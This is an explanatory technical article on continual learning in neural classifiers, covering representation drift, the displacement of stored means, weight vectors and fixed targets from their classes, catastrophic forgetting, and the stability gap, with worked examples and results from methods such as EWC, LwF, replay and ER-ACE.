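# Representation drift and prototype displacement in neural networks trained on sequential tasks

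## What moves when a classifier learns one task after another?

A classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a set of classes. Normally it trains on examples of all the classes mixed together. In continual learning, it trains on some classes and then on others, often without access to the earlier data. The later training tends to ruin performance on the earlier classes, and explanations of the damage often involve two kinds of movement. Representation drift is a change in the internal features the network computes for the same images. Prototype displacement is a mismatch between the vector the network uses to represent an old class and the current features of that class's images. The two often occur together, and much of the literature uses one word for both, but either can happen alone.

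### The parts of a classifier

All the layers of the network except the last form the *feature extractor*, a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, typically of several hundred numbers. That vector is the input's *features*, or its representation. The last layer, the *classifier head*, holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and computes a score:

$$s_c(x) = \langle w_c, f(x)\rangle = \|w_c\|\,\|f(x)\|\cos\theta_c(x),$$

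where $\theta_c(x)$ is the angle between the two vectors. The network predicts the class with the highest score. (Many heads also add a constant $b_c$ for each class.) A class can therefore win because its weight vector points the right way or because its weight vector is long.

The *class mean* is the average feature vector of a class's data. Write $f_t$ for the feature extractor after task $t$ and $D_c$ for the data of class $c$; then

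$$\mu_c^t = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c} f_t(x).$$

The superscript matters, since the same images passed through a later network give a different mean.

A *prototype* is any vector that stands for a class when the system classifies an input. One kind is the *stored mean*, which the system computes once, while it has the class's data, and then keeps. A nearest-class-mean classifier ignores the head and assigns $x$ to the class whose stored mean is closest to $f(x)$. Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020) used "prototype" for this stored mean in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*. According to *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026), a nearest-class-mean rule on top of a powerful pre-trained feature extractor is now the prevailing choice when new classes keep arriving, with closeness measured by angle.

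In an ordinary network, the *weight vector* $w_c$ represents class $c$, and training can change it at every step. A weight vector can also be a stored class mean. *CASP* (2026), a method for learning new classes from a few images each, copies class means directly into the head and leaves the old ones unchanged afterwards. *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) also sets new weight vectors from class means and freezes them, but warns that frozen prototypes can become misaligned when the feature extractor changes.

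The last case is the *fixed target*, a vector that the designer chooses in advance and that stays in place while training moves the features towards it. *Evolving from Unknown to Known* (2025) sets up as many targets as the feature vector has dimensions, all at equal angles to each other, and assigns them to classes as they appear. Other designs add targets as they go because, as *Enhancing Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning through Neural Collapse* (2025) argues, a frame built for an exact number of classes requires knowing all future classes beforehand. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) also adds targets this way. The drawback is that keeping the targets as far apart as possible forces the old "fixed" ones to turn relative to one another. The cosine between any two of $K$ maximally spread vectors is $-1/(K-1)$, which changes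 from about −0.11 to −0.05 when the number of classes goes from 10 to 20.

### Drift and displacement

The representation drift of an input $x$ is the vector $f_t(x) - f_{t-1}(x)$, the change in its features between two points in training, $t-1$ and $t$. Neuroscientists use the similar term "representational drift" for activity patterns that change while behaviour stays stable, as in *Memory engram stability and flexibility*. Here, "drift" means any change in the features, whether or not accuracy falls.

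Displacement is a gap between a prototype and the current class mean. For a stored mean $m_c$ it is the distance $\|\mu_c^t - m_c\|$. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, use the name prototype drift for the change in the class mean over a single task, although the stored vector is the one thing that has stayed put. This change is the vector $\Delta_c^t$ that leads from the old mean, $\mu_c^{t-1}$, to the new one, $\mu_c^t$, and $\delta_c^t$ is its length. If a system stored the mean after task $s$ and never corrected it, the total gap after task $t$ is the length of $\Delta_c^{s+1} + \dots + \Delta_c^t$. The steps may pile up or partly cancel.

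Because a mean is linear, $\Delta_c^t$ equals the average of the drift vectors of the class's own images. Over one task, the distance between a stored mean and the class's new mean is therefore at most the average distance the images moved, and it can be zero even if every image moved.

For a weight vector $w_c$, the gap is better measured by angle than by distance, because $w_c$ and the features may have quite different lengths. The angle is taken between $w_c$ and $\mu_c^t - \mu_G^t$, where $\mu_G^t$ is the average of all the class means. The same angle works for a fixed target.

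Representations can drift without displacing a class's prototype, the mean of its features. For example, an old class might consist of two images with features at (4, 1) and (4, −1), so its mean is (4, 0). If training on new classes moves these features to (5, 0) and (3, 0), each shifts by about 1.4, but the mean is still (4, 0) and a stored mean is still exact.

In the second case, the feature extractor is frozen, so the features don't drift, but the head keeps training. The old class's weight vector starts at (1, 0), pointing straight at the class mean, and ends at (0.6, 0.8). This displacement, which happens without drift, turns the vector by 53 degrees and lowers its score at the class mean from 4 to 2.4. A stored mean would still be accurate, which is a good reason to combine stored means with frozen extractors.

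The choice of prototype also matters when the scores don't change. If training rotated the whole plane and the head by 90 degrees, every score would stay the same. But the class mean would move from (4, 0) to (0, 4), and a stored mean left at (4, 0) would be 5.7 away from it.

Xu and Krawczyk (2026) note in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* that using stored class means biases predictions towards the most recently trained classes. The new classes' means are accurate because they come from the current network, while the old classes' means were computed before the network's features changed. Recomputing the old means would fix this but requires the old data. Experimenters who have kept that data do recompute the means, but use these *oracle means* only for comparison.

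### Tasks, boundaries and forgetting

In the standard experiment, the classes arrive in groups called tasks, and each class belongs to only one task. A *task boundary* is the point in training where a new task's data begin to arrive. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) gives the example of a network that sees pianos and guitars first, then saxophones and violins. In *task-incremental learning*, the experimenter tells the network at test time which pair an image belongs to, so it only has to choose within that pair, usually with a separate head for each task. In *class-incremental learning*, it must choose among all four instruments, including between a piano and a violin, which it never had to separate during training. *Exemplar-free* versions of either setting also forbid storing old examples, to protect privacy or save memory. Sharp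 boundaries are partly a simplification for experiments, since real data can shift gradually and classes can come back.

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the rapid and drastic loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that the effects do not cancel out, even after a little training on the new data. The same network can learn both tasks if their training examples are interleaved, so limited capacity does not explain the forgetting.

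The amount of forgetting depends heavily on the setting. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each and trained a network on them in order. With no protection against forgetting, the network averaged 84.3% accuracy in the task-incremental version and 19.9% in the class-incremental version. A network that always got the last two digits right and the other eight wrong would score about 20%. Training on all ten digits at once gave 98.2% in the class-incremental version.

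### Ways to train on the next task

*Plain fine-tuning* minimises only the loss on the new data. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) describe a version that keeps the old classes' weight vectors fixed and trains the shared layers at a low learning rate. The features then move away from the fixed weight vectors.

*Replay* stores a small number of old examples in a buffer and mixes them into the new training data. Training minimises the sum of the losses on the current and replayed data. The old classes therefore still influence both the features and the head, but only through the examples in the buffer.

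*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) anchors the network's weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss on a new task B. If $d_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved from its value at the end of the old task A, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,d_i^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts, and $F_i$, from the Fisher information, estimates how sharply task A's loss rises when weight $i$ changes. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly if the weight mattered more to task A.

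*Learning without Forgetting* (LwF) instead constrains the network's outputs. Before training, Li and Hoiem record the old network's class probabilities on the new task's images. They then train the network to reproduce those probabilities for the old classes while it learns the new ones. This needs no old data, but it constrains the network only on new images, which may represent the old ones poorly.

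None of these methods keeps the features themselves fixed. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias compared them on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks of ten classes each. The figures are average accuracy over all ten tasks at the end of training.

| Training method | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 76.3% | 8.2% |
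| LwF | 78.6% | 25.6% |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 76.4% | 37.6% |
| All data at once | 78.8% | 49.8% |

EWC works almost as well as possible in the task-incremental setting but barely helps in the class-incremental setting. This is probably because protecting old weights or outputs never lets the network compare classes from different tasks, as van de Ven and colleagues hypothesize. They pre-trained their networks' convolutional layers on a similar dataset and then froze them, so only the fully connected layers above could drift.

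EWC does not always fail that completely. In *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, Xu and Krawczyk train the whole feature extractor from scratch on CIFAR-100 and report 30.9% for EWC and 31.9% for LwF in class-incremental learning after ten tasks, and 17.0% and 17.6% when the same classes are split into twenty. This experiment differs from the one above in too many ways to tell which difference raises EWC's score. EWC's earlier successes came largely on easier problems. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on MNIST with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that it forgets much less than plain training, though it learns the new task slightly less well. Both tests use the same ten digits as classes throughout, so the network never has to distinguish new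 classes from old ones.

### The geometry of a fully trained classifier

To say that a prototype has left its place, one needs some idea of where its place was. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets and kept going after the training error had reached zero. The features and the head settled into a very regular arrangement, which they called *neural collapse*. With $C$ classes, it has four properties:

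- The features of each class shrink onto their class mean. If $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, then $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
- The class means, measured from their common centre $\mu_G$, become equally long and spread out as far as possible: $\cos(\mu_c - \mu_G,\ \mu_{c'} - \mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$ for every pair of different classes. Three classes sit at 120 degrees to each other.
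- The head's weight vectors line up with the class means, up to one common scale factor $\alpha$: $w_c \to \alpha\,(\mu_c - \mu_G)$.
- The head's decision becomes a nearest-class-mean decision: $\arg\max_c\,(\langle w_c, f(x)\rangle + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|f(x) - \mu_c\|$.

In this state, the different kinds of prototype match. The weight vector points along the class mean, a mean stored at that moment is exact, and equally spaced fixed targets have the same shape that training reaches by itself. Both displacements start at zero.

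However, neural collapse describes the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that it does not hold on test images for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. Images the network did not train on still scatter around their class means, and the mean of the training images can differ somewhat from the mean of the whole class even before any drift.

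Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, find that in class-incremental learning the arrangement the network is heading for also changes after each task, because the number of classes has grown. If replay gives every class an equal share of each batch, the regular arrangement forms again over old and new classes together, but only for the current data and the buffer. Without replay, the old classes' features contract towards the origin and their weight vectors lose their distinct directions. In task-incremental learning, each head reaches its own neural collapse, but the class means of different tasks have no common alignment.

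The new classes start outside any such arrangement. Harun and Kanan (2025) point out in *A Good Start Matters* that the weight vectors for new classes are normally initialized at random, regardless of where the features of those classes fall, and that this makes the loss jump at the task boundary.

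## What happens to the old classes in the first steps of a new task?

New images cause the jump in loss at a task boundary, but much of the resulting change is to the features of the old classes. The network has never trained on the new classes, so the existing feature extractor often places their features inside or between the clusters of old classes. In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022) found that the old classes' features move sharply within a few updates, even with replay. In their experiments, the network receives each new image once, in batches of ten, and trains on each batch together with ten old images from the replay buffer.

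### The push on the old weight vectors

The usual training loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy. Write $z = f(x)$ for the features of an image and $s_c = \langle w_c, z\rangle$ for the score of class $c$. The network turns scores into probabilities, and the loss is small when the correct class $j$ has a probability near 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_j = -s_j + \log\sum_k e^{s_k}.$$

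Let $y_c$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Differentiating $\ell$ by the score $s_c$ gives $p_c - y_c$. Since $s_c$ is the product of $w_c$ and $z$, the chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - y_c)\,z, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,w_c.$$

For a new image, $y_c = 0$ for every old class, so a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes each old class's weight vector by $-\eta\,p_c\,z$. This moves the vector directly away from the new image's features, and the shift is largest for the old class to which the network assigns the highest probability.

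For example, suppose two old classes have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), a new class starts at (0, 0), and an image of the new class has features (0.8, 0.6). The scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. One step of size 0.5 gives:

| Class | Weight vector before | Probability for the new image | Weight vector after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old class 1 | (1, 0) | 0.44 | (0.82, −0.13) |
| Old class 2 | (0, 1) | 0.36 | (−0.14, 0.89) |
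| New class | (0, 0) | 0.20 | (0.32, 0.24) |

Suppose the images of old class 1 cluster around (1, 0). The cluster hasn't moved, but the class's weight vector has turned by 9 degrees, and its score at the centre of the cluster has dropped from 1 to 0.82. The new class's score there has risen from 0 to 0.32. After two more steps on the same image, with all features held fixed, the new class would outscore the old one there, by 0.82 to 0.55.

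Replay should counteract this, since a replayed image of class 1 pulls $w_1$ back towards its cluster. But the pull is proportional to $1 - p_1$, so it is weak once the network has learned class 1 and gives its images a probability close to 1. Trained weight vectors are usually much longer than those in the example. If the two old vectors were (5, 0) and (0, 5), the new image would give class 1 a probability of 0.72, while a replayed image at (1, 0) would give it 0.987. The new image's push on $w_1$ would then be about 54 times as strong as the replayed image's pull.

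Caccia and colleagues score classes by the cosine between the weight vector and the features, so a weight vector affects the scores only through its direction. In their plots of the second task, the old classes' weight vectors still lie at their clusters after one update. After 100 updates with plain replay, they are far away. By the end of the task, the images have formed clusters again, but the weight vectors still don't line up with them.

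### Why the old features move too

In the example, the gradient for the new image's features is (0.44, 0.36), so training moves those features away from both old weight vectors. But it can only do this by changing the feature extractor, which also processes the old images.

The simplest case is a feature extractor whose last layer is linear, $z = Ah$, where $h$ is the output of the layer below. Write $g$ for the gradient $\partial \ell/\partial z$. One step on the new image changes $A$ by $-\eta\,g\,h^\top$. The features of any other image, whose output at the layer below is $h'$, therefore change by

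$$\Delta z' = -\eta\,\langle h, h'\rangle\, g.$$

The old image's representation moves in the same direction as the new one's, by an amount that depends on their similarity in the layer below, $\langle h, h'\rangle$. If $\langle h, h'\rangle$ is 0.5, an old image at (1, 0) moves to (0.89, −0.09). This movement does not depend on what would suit the old class. When training changes all the layers, a matrix replaces the single number $\langle h, h'\rangle$, and different old images can move in different directions.

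Replay can also move the old features. Once the new images have turned the weight vector $w_1$, the gradient for a replayed image of class 1 pulls that image's features towards the vector's new direction.

### Measuring the jump

Caccia and colleagues tested whether comparisons with old classes cause the movement by varying which images the loss compares. In their method, ER-AML (experience replay with asymmetric metric learning), the loss on each new image pulls its features towards those of images in the same class and pushes them away from those of a set of other images, called *negatives*. They compared a version that draws negatives from all classes, including the old ones in the buffer, with one that draws them only from classes in the incoming batch. Replayed images have a separate cross-entropy loss over all classes.

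The researchers scaled features to length one and measured how far the features of buffered images moved in a single update, $\|f_{\theta^t}(x) - f_{\theta^{t+1}}(x)\|$, over a sequence of five tasks. With negatives from all classes, the movement jumped at task boundaries, and restricting the negatives to the incoming classes reduced the jumps. At the switch between two tasks, the gradient on the old classes' features also rose sharply with negatives from all classes, but it fell with negatives from only the incoming classes.

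Accuracy followed the same pattern. Split CIFAR-10 divides CIFAR-10's ten classes into five tasks of two. With a buffer of 20 images per class, plain replay reached 26.7%, ER-AML with all negatives 28.5%, and ER-AML with incoming negatives 41.9%. The two versions of ER-AML differ only in which images they push apart, so the comparison between them is the best evidence for the mechanism.

Movement averaged over the whole second task shows the difference less clearly. In a variant of ER-AML with a different metric-learning loss, buffered images moved 0.025 on average with incoming negatives, compared with 0.030 and 0.032 for the two alternatives, and the uncertainties were as large as ±0.018. The difference is mostly at the task boundary, which fits with coarser, epoch-by-epoch measurements that also find the most movement at task transitions.

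### Removing the push

The same idea works with ordinary cross-entropy. *ER-ACE* (experience replay with asymmetric cross-entropy) uses one set of classes for the new images and another for the replayed ones. If $X_{\text{in}}$ is the incoming batch, $X_{\text{buf}}$ the replayed batch, $C_{\text{in}}$ the classes in the incoming batch and $C_{\text{all}}$ all classes seen so far, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(X_{\text{in}};\, C_{\text{in}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(X_{\text{buf}};\, C_{\text{all}}).$$

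The first term computes probabilities only over $C_{\text{in}}$. An old class that is missing from the incoming batch has no probability there, so its weight vector gets no gradient from the new images, and its term drops out of the sum for $z$. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would not move. The network first learns to separate the new classes from one another. It learns to separate them from the old classes through the second term, once some of the new images have entered the buffer.

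This removes the direct push on the old weight vectors, but separating the new classes from each other still changes the shared layers, and replayed images of new classes still push on the old weight vectors. Some of that push is necessary. An earlier method, SS-IL, restricts the classes in both loss terms, so it never compares new classes with old ones, and in Caccia and colleagues' tests it did worse than chance on the task it was learning.

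The table shows final accuracy on Split CIFAR-10, with and without *augmentation*, which means randomly altering the training images.

| Buffer (images per class) | Augmentation | Plain replay | ER-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 19.7% | 35.6% |
| 5 | Yes | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| 20 | No | 26.7% | 42.6% |
| 20 | Yes | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 100 | No | 38.7% | 52.2% |
| 100 | Yes | 49.4% | 53.7% |

ER-ACE beats plain replay throughout, but augmentation alone closes most of the gap at 20 buffered images per class. Augmentation mainly keeps the network from memorising the few images in the buffer, and doesn't stop the old classes from being displaced. So plain replay probably does badly because the new images displace the old classes and the buffer is too small to move them back properly, and each problem makes the other worse. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks with 100 buffered images per class, plain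 replay reached 19.8% accuracy and ER-ACE 25.8%. Training on all the classes mixed together with the same amount of computation gave 28.3%.

When the buffer is small, the damage to old classes is not mainly due to class imbalance in the batches, where new classes fill one half and all the old ones share the other. Caccia and colleagues tested this by replaying enough old images to balance the classes, then comparing plain replay with SS-IL. With 20 images per class in the buffer, SS-IL still scored 30.3% against 21.0% for plain replay. With 100 images per class, the scores were 39.1% and 37.8%, a gap too small to show much about larger buffers.

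Later comparisons mostly favour ER-ACE too. In *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026), ER-ACE beats plain replay in 11 of 12 comparisons on three image datasets, by 0.1 to 16 points.

Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026), in *Beyond Class Marginals*, point out that under ER-ACE the replayed images still exert a push of their own. Suppose the head has a constant $b_c$ for each class. If class $c$ appears in neither the incoming nor the replayed batch, the gradient for its constant is

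$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_c} = \sum_{x\in X_{\text{buf}}} p_c(x) > 0,$$

so plain gradient descent lowers $b_c$ at every step until an image of class $c$ comes back. That can take a long time. With 200 stored classes and eight replayed images per step, a class chosen at random returned after about 25 steps on average, but the longest wait in 3,000 steps was 263. Dai and colleagues instead went through the classes in shuffled order, like a deck of cards, which cut the longest wait to 49 and raised final accuracy by 0.72 to 1.67 points in their main tests. Those tests used a head without constants, however, so the falling $b_c$ can't be the whole explanation for the gain.

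The overlap between new images and old clusters also poorly predicts which classes the network will have forgotten by the end of the task. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) reports that some old classes were forgotten far more than others even when every old class had the same number of replayed images. An earlier proposal was to predict which classes would be forgotten most from the average score the network gives each old class on the new images before training on them begins. This worked moderately well for the second task, but by the third task on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the score's rank correlation with forgetting was only 0.25.

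Tamajo and colleagues got better predictions by tracking gradients in the last layer throughout the task. The best single predictor was the mismatch between the gradient from a class's few replayed images and the gradient its full original data would have given. The new classes' push on the old class's weight vector added some predictive information. Classes that were pushed hardest also tended to have the largest mismatch, and controlled experiments were consistent with the push causing part of that mismatch. These results refine the 2022 account more than they contradict it. The damage still occurs in the first steps, but how much of it lasts depends on how well the few replayed images can guide the repair.

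### The stability gap

Researchers long missed much of this damage because they usually tested networks only at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested after every update instead. Accuracy on the old tasks fell sharply at each task boundary and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the *stability gap*.

Accuracy on old classes can fall almost to zero. A network trained with replay on Split-MiniImagenet (100 classes in 20 tasks) ended with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy each old task reached at any point after the network had learned it averaged 0.5%. Testing only every 1,000 updates would have put this average at 3.6%.

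The gap can occur without new classes. De Lange and colleagues also trained on three tasks that each contained all ten handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle in each task. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by only 6.6 points, but the average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues explain the stability gap by splitting the gradient into a part that learns the new task and a part that protects the old ones. When the new task begins, the protective part is close to zero because the network already fits the replayed images well. The first updates are therefore driven almost entirely by the new task. The replay gradient grows only after these updates have damaged performance on the old classes, so the recovery is largely relearning. The same reasoning applies to methods without replay. The gradient of the EWC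 penalty for weight $i$ is $\lambda F_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is how far the weight has moved since the previous task, so it is zero at the first step. LwF compares the network's outputs with those it gave before the new task, and at the first step the two are identical. De Lange and colleagues found stability gaps with both methods.

If this is right, storing more old data shouldn't prevent the gap, since a thousand images with near-zero gradients protect no better than ten. Experiments support this. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports the gap with two standard optimisers in networks that keep training on all the old data, and reduces it by rescaling the updates. *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap* (Kamath, 2024) reports the gap even when every task came from the same distribution, so neither new classes nor changed images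 can explain it there. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) argues that researchers should work on how the optimiser reaches a solution as well as on which loss it minimises.

Similar dips appear outside image classification. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026), the small language model Qwen3-0.6B loses much of its earlier behaviour early in fine-tuning and then regains part of it.

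Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart in three tasks, each of which scrambled the agent's observations differently. The agents kept practising all the earlier tasks in equal proportions. Performance on earlier tasks still dropped sharply after at least one switch for all four learning algorithms, over 50 runs each. The researchers then tested networks on the straight line between the weights before and after learning a task. For two of the algorithms, these networks did about as well on the first task as the endpoints, so a path to the new solution without the dip existed, but training did not follow it. For the other two, performance also dropped along the straight line.

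### Is the head or the feature extractor to blame?

Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, tested the same networks with the ordinary classification head and with a nearest-class-mean classifier. The second classifier used oracle means, so its prototypes always matched the current features. The stability gap here is the largest drop in old-task accuracy during the new task, as a share of the accuracy before that task. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, the gap was 54.0% with the head and 13.9% with the oracle means. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it was 61.6% with the head and 28.8% with the oracle means for five tasks, and 49.2% and 12.1% for ten.

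So most of the gap in these tests came from the head. But because oracle means move along with the features, the result shows only that the old classes stayed fairly easy to tell apart, and their features may still have moved. Łapacz and colleagues also tested only once per epoch, so they could have missed a brief collapse of the features in the first few updates.

The features matter too. In De Lange and colleagues' task-incremental tests, each task has its own head, so the new classes can't push on the old weight vectors. EWC and LwF still show a stability gap, so the damage must come through the shared layers.

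In the bachelor's thesis *Mind the Gap*, Hage (2025) tested a method that restrains those layers directly. *Layerwise proximal replay* multiplies the gradient at a layer by the matrix $(I + \omega Z^\top Z)^{-1}$, where the rows of $Z$ are the layer's inputs from old images and $\omega$ sets the strength. This shrinks updates in the directions that old images use, so the overlap between old and new images counts for less in the formula for $\Delta z'$ above. On rotated digits, with all the old data available for training, the method reduced the stability gap at every learning rate from 0.01 to 1.0, but the network learned the later tasks less well.

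In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) gradually raised the weight of the new task's images from zero to its normal value on Split CIFAR-10. This weight multiplies every gradient from the new images, so at first those gradients change the old classes' weight vectors and the shared layers only slightly. Training on replayed images can then counteract the changes before the new gradients reach full strength. Old-task accuracy dropped much less than with an abrupt switch. This supports the view that the sudden start causes much of the damage, though it can't show how much of the damage comes from the head and how much from the features.

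## How does a prototype come to sit away from its class?

Gradually increasing the weight on a new task's loss makes the first updates smaller, but a prototype can still be far from its class when the task ends. How this happens depends on whether the prototype is a stored mean, a weight vector or a fixed target.

### Stored means

Suppose a system stored the mean $m_a$ of an old class $a$ several tasks ago. The gap between it and the current class mean is

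$$v_a = \mu_a^t - m_a.$$

An image of class $a$ now has features $z = \mu_a^t + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the image's own deviation from the mean. A nearest-class-mean classifier compares its distance to $m_a$ with its distance to the mean $\mu_n$ of a new class, which is up to date:

$$\|z-\mu_n\|^2 - \|z-m_a\|^2 = \|\mu_a^t-\mu_n\|^2 - \|v_a\|^2 + 2\langle \varepsilon,\ \mu_a^t-\mu_n-v_a\rangle.$$

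The classifier picks the old class if this quantity is positive. The deviations average to zero over the class, so on average the old class's gap lowers the quantity by its full squared length, $\|v_a\|^2$. The new class has no gap, so there is no matching term to offset this.

The comparison between two old classes comes out differently. If class $b$ has moved by the same vector $v$ as class $a$, then

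$$\|z-m_b\|^2 - \|z-m_a\|^2 = \|m_a-m_b\|^2 + 2\langle m_a-m_b,\ v+\varepsilon\rangle.$$

Only the component of $v$ along the line between the two stored means matters here, and if $v$ points in a random direction, that component is small when the features have several hundred dimensions. A shift shared by the old classes therefore causes little confusion among them, but it puts them all at a disadvantage against the new classes.

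For example, suppose the stored means are (0, 0) for class $a$ and (4, 0) for class $b$, and both classes then move by (0, 3). A new class has its mean at (0, 5). An image at the current centre of class $a$, (0, 3), is 3 away from its own stored mean, 5 away from that of class $b$ and only 2 away from the new class, so the classifier assigns it to the new class. An image at the current centre of class $b$, (4, 3), is 3 away from its own stored mean and about 4.5 away from the new class, so the classifier still assigns it to class $b$. Both stored means are displaced by the same amount, but only class $a$ is close enough to the new class for its centre to be misclassified.

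In *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, Xu and Krawczyk measured these gaps on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. After the last task, they froze the network and, for each of the 90 old classes, measured the distance from the stored prototype to the oracle mean. All three methods they compared try to move the stored means along with the features, but gaps remained, and their size varied by class. The gaps should be smaller when the feature extractor is pre-trained, because researchers then usually fine-tune it at a very low learning rate, so the features drift less.

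A stale mean can also distort the head's training, before anyone uses the mean to classify. In *prototype rehearsal*, the system generates artificial features around each stored mean and trains the head on them in place of old images. Xu and Krawczyk argue in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal* that, as the features drift, these artificial features increasingly fall in regions that contain no features from real images of the class. The head then learns to recognise the class in the wrong place, so its weight vector for the class is displaced along with the stored mean.

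### Weight vectors

Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, pointed out that nothing ties a head's weight vectors to the feature extractor. Whenever $f$ changes, every $w_c$ has to change to match, or the scores shift in unintended ways. Their method keeps up to 2,000 old images, called exemplars, and uses the average features of each class's exemplars as that class's prototype. It recomputes these features with the current network, so the prototypes follow changes in $f$, whereas stored features would go out of date.

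Rebuffi and colleagues then compared three classifiers that used the same learned features: the head, the exemplar means, and oracle means. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over all training stages.

| New classes per task | Head | Exemplar means | Oracle means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.6% | 57.0% | 59.3% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 64.1% | 64.5% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 67.2% | 67.5% |
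| 50 | 68.2% | 68.6% | 68.7% |

With 50 classes per task, there is only one task boundary, and the head does almost as well as the means. With two classes per task, there are 49, and the head falls 20 points behind. Both use the same features in each row, so the gap comes from the head alone. But the table doesn't show how much of the gap arises because the weight vectors fail to follow the features and how much because the new classes push on the old weight vectors, which also happens at every boundary.

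The other networks in the experiment made errors that favoured particular classes. The network trained with plain fine-tuning assigned every image to a class from the last task. When Rebuffi and colleagues froze the features after the first task and each weight vector after its own task, the errors favoured classes from the first task. The features and weight vectors hadn't moved since they were learned, but the features suited the first task's classes better, so a bias towards some classes isn't enough to prove displacement.

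#### Weight vectors can miss their class without any drift

A weight vector can also start out in the wrong place. In *Incremental Prototype Tuning for Class Incremental Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) froze a large pre-trained image model and trained only one vector per class, comparing it with the features by cosine similarity. In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors and the CIFAR-10 features, some vectors lay far from the dense centre of their own class, and some close to another class.

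At each stage, the new vectors compete only with each other, because the old classes' images are gone and the loss leaves out the old vectors. Once a new vector separates its class from the others in the same stage, the loss does little to pull it closer to the centre of its class, and nothing keeps it out of the region that an old class occupies. ER-ACE also leaves the old classes out of the loss on new images, but it relies on replay to separate new classes from old ones, and the frozen model here had no replay.

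Deng and colleagues measured the damage by the share of classes where most of the images the classifier assigned to the class belonged elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, they trained on half the classes first, then on the rest in equal stages. With 5 stages, 7% of classes met this criterion and final accuracy was 72.1%. With 25 stages, 26% did and final accuracy was 58.0%. The frozen features were identical in both cases. Because this measure counts wrong predictions rather than distances, a class with a well-placed vector in a crowded region could also meet the criterion, but crowding doesn't grow with the number of stages.

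The remedy was to keep a few extra vectors for each class that approximate the spread of its features, and to train the head to classify all of these vectors, old and new, at every stage. With 25 stages, the share of failing classes stayed at 7% and accuracy at 74.8%, close to the 77.9% from training on all classes together. The extra vectors remained valid because the features did not change.

An old class's weight vector can also move away from the class when the features are frozen. *Teamwork Is Not Always Good* (2023) tested this in a text classifier built on the language model BERT by freezing the feature extractor and training the head on new classes without any protection. Training moved the old classes' weights away from values that had suited them, and those classes then scored too low to be predicted. Xu and Krawczyk prove a related result for fixed features and a small, constant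 number of replayed examples per class. As the number of tasks grows, the probability the head assigns to an old class on that class's images tends to zero. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because the number of classes also grows without limit, and a head that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have the same limit.

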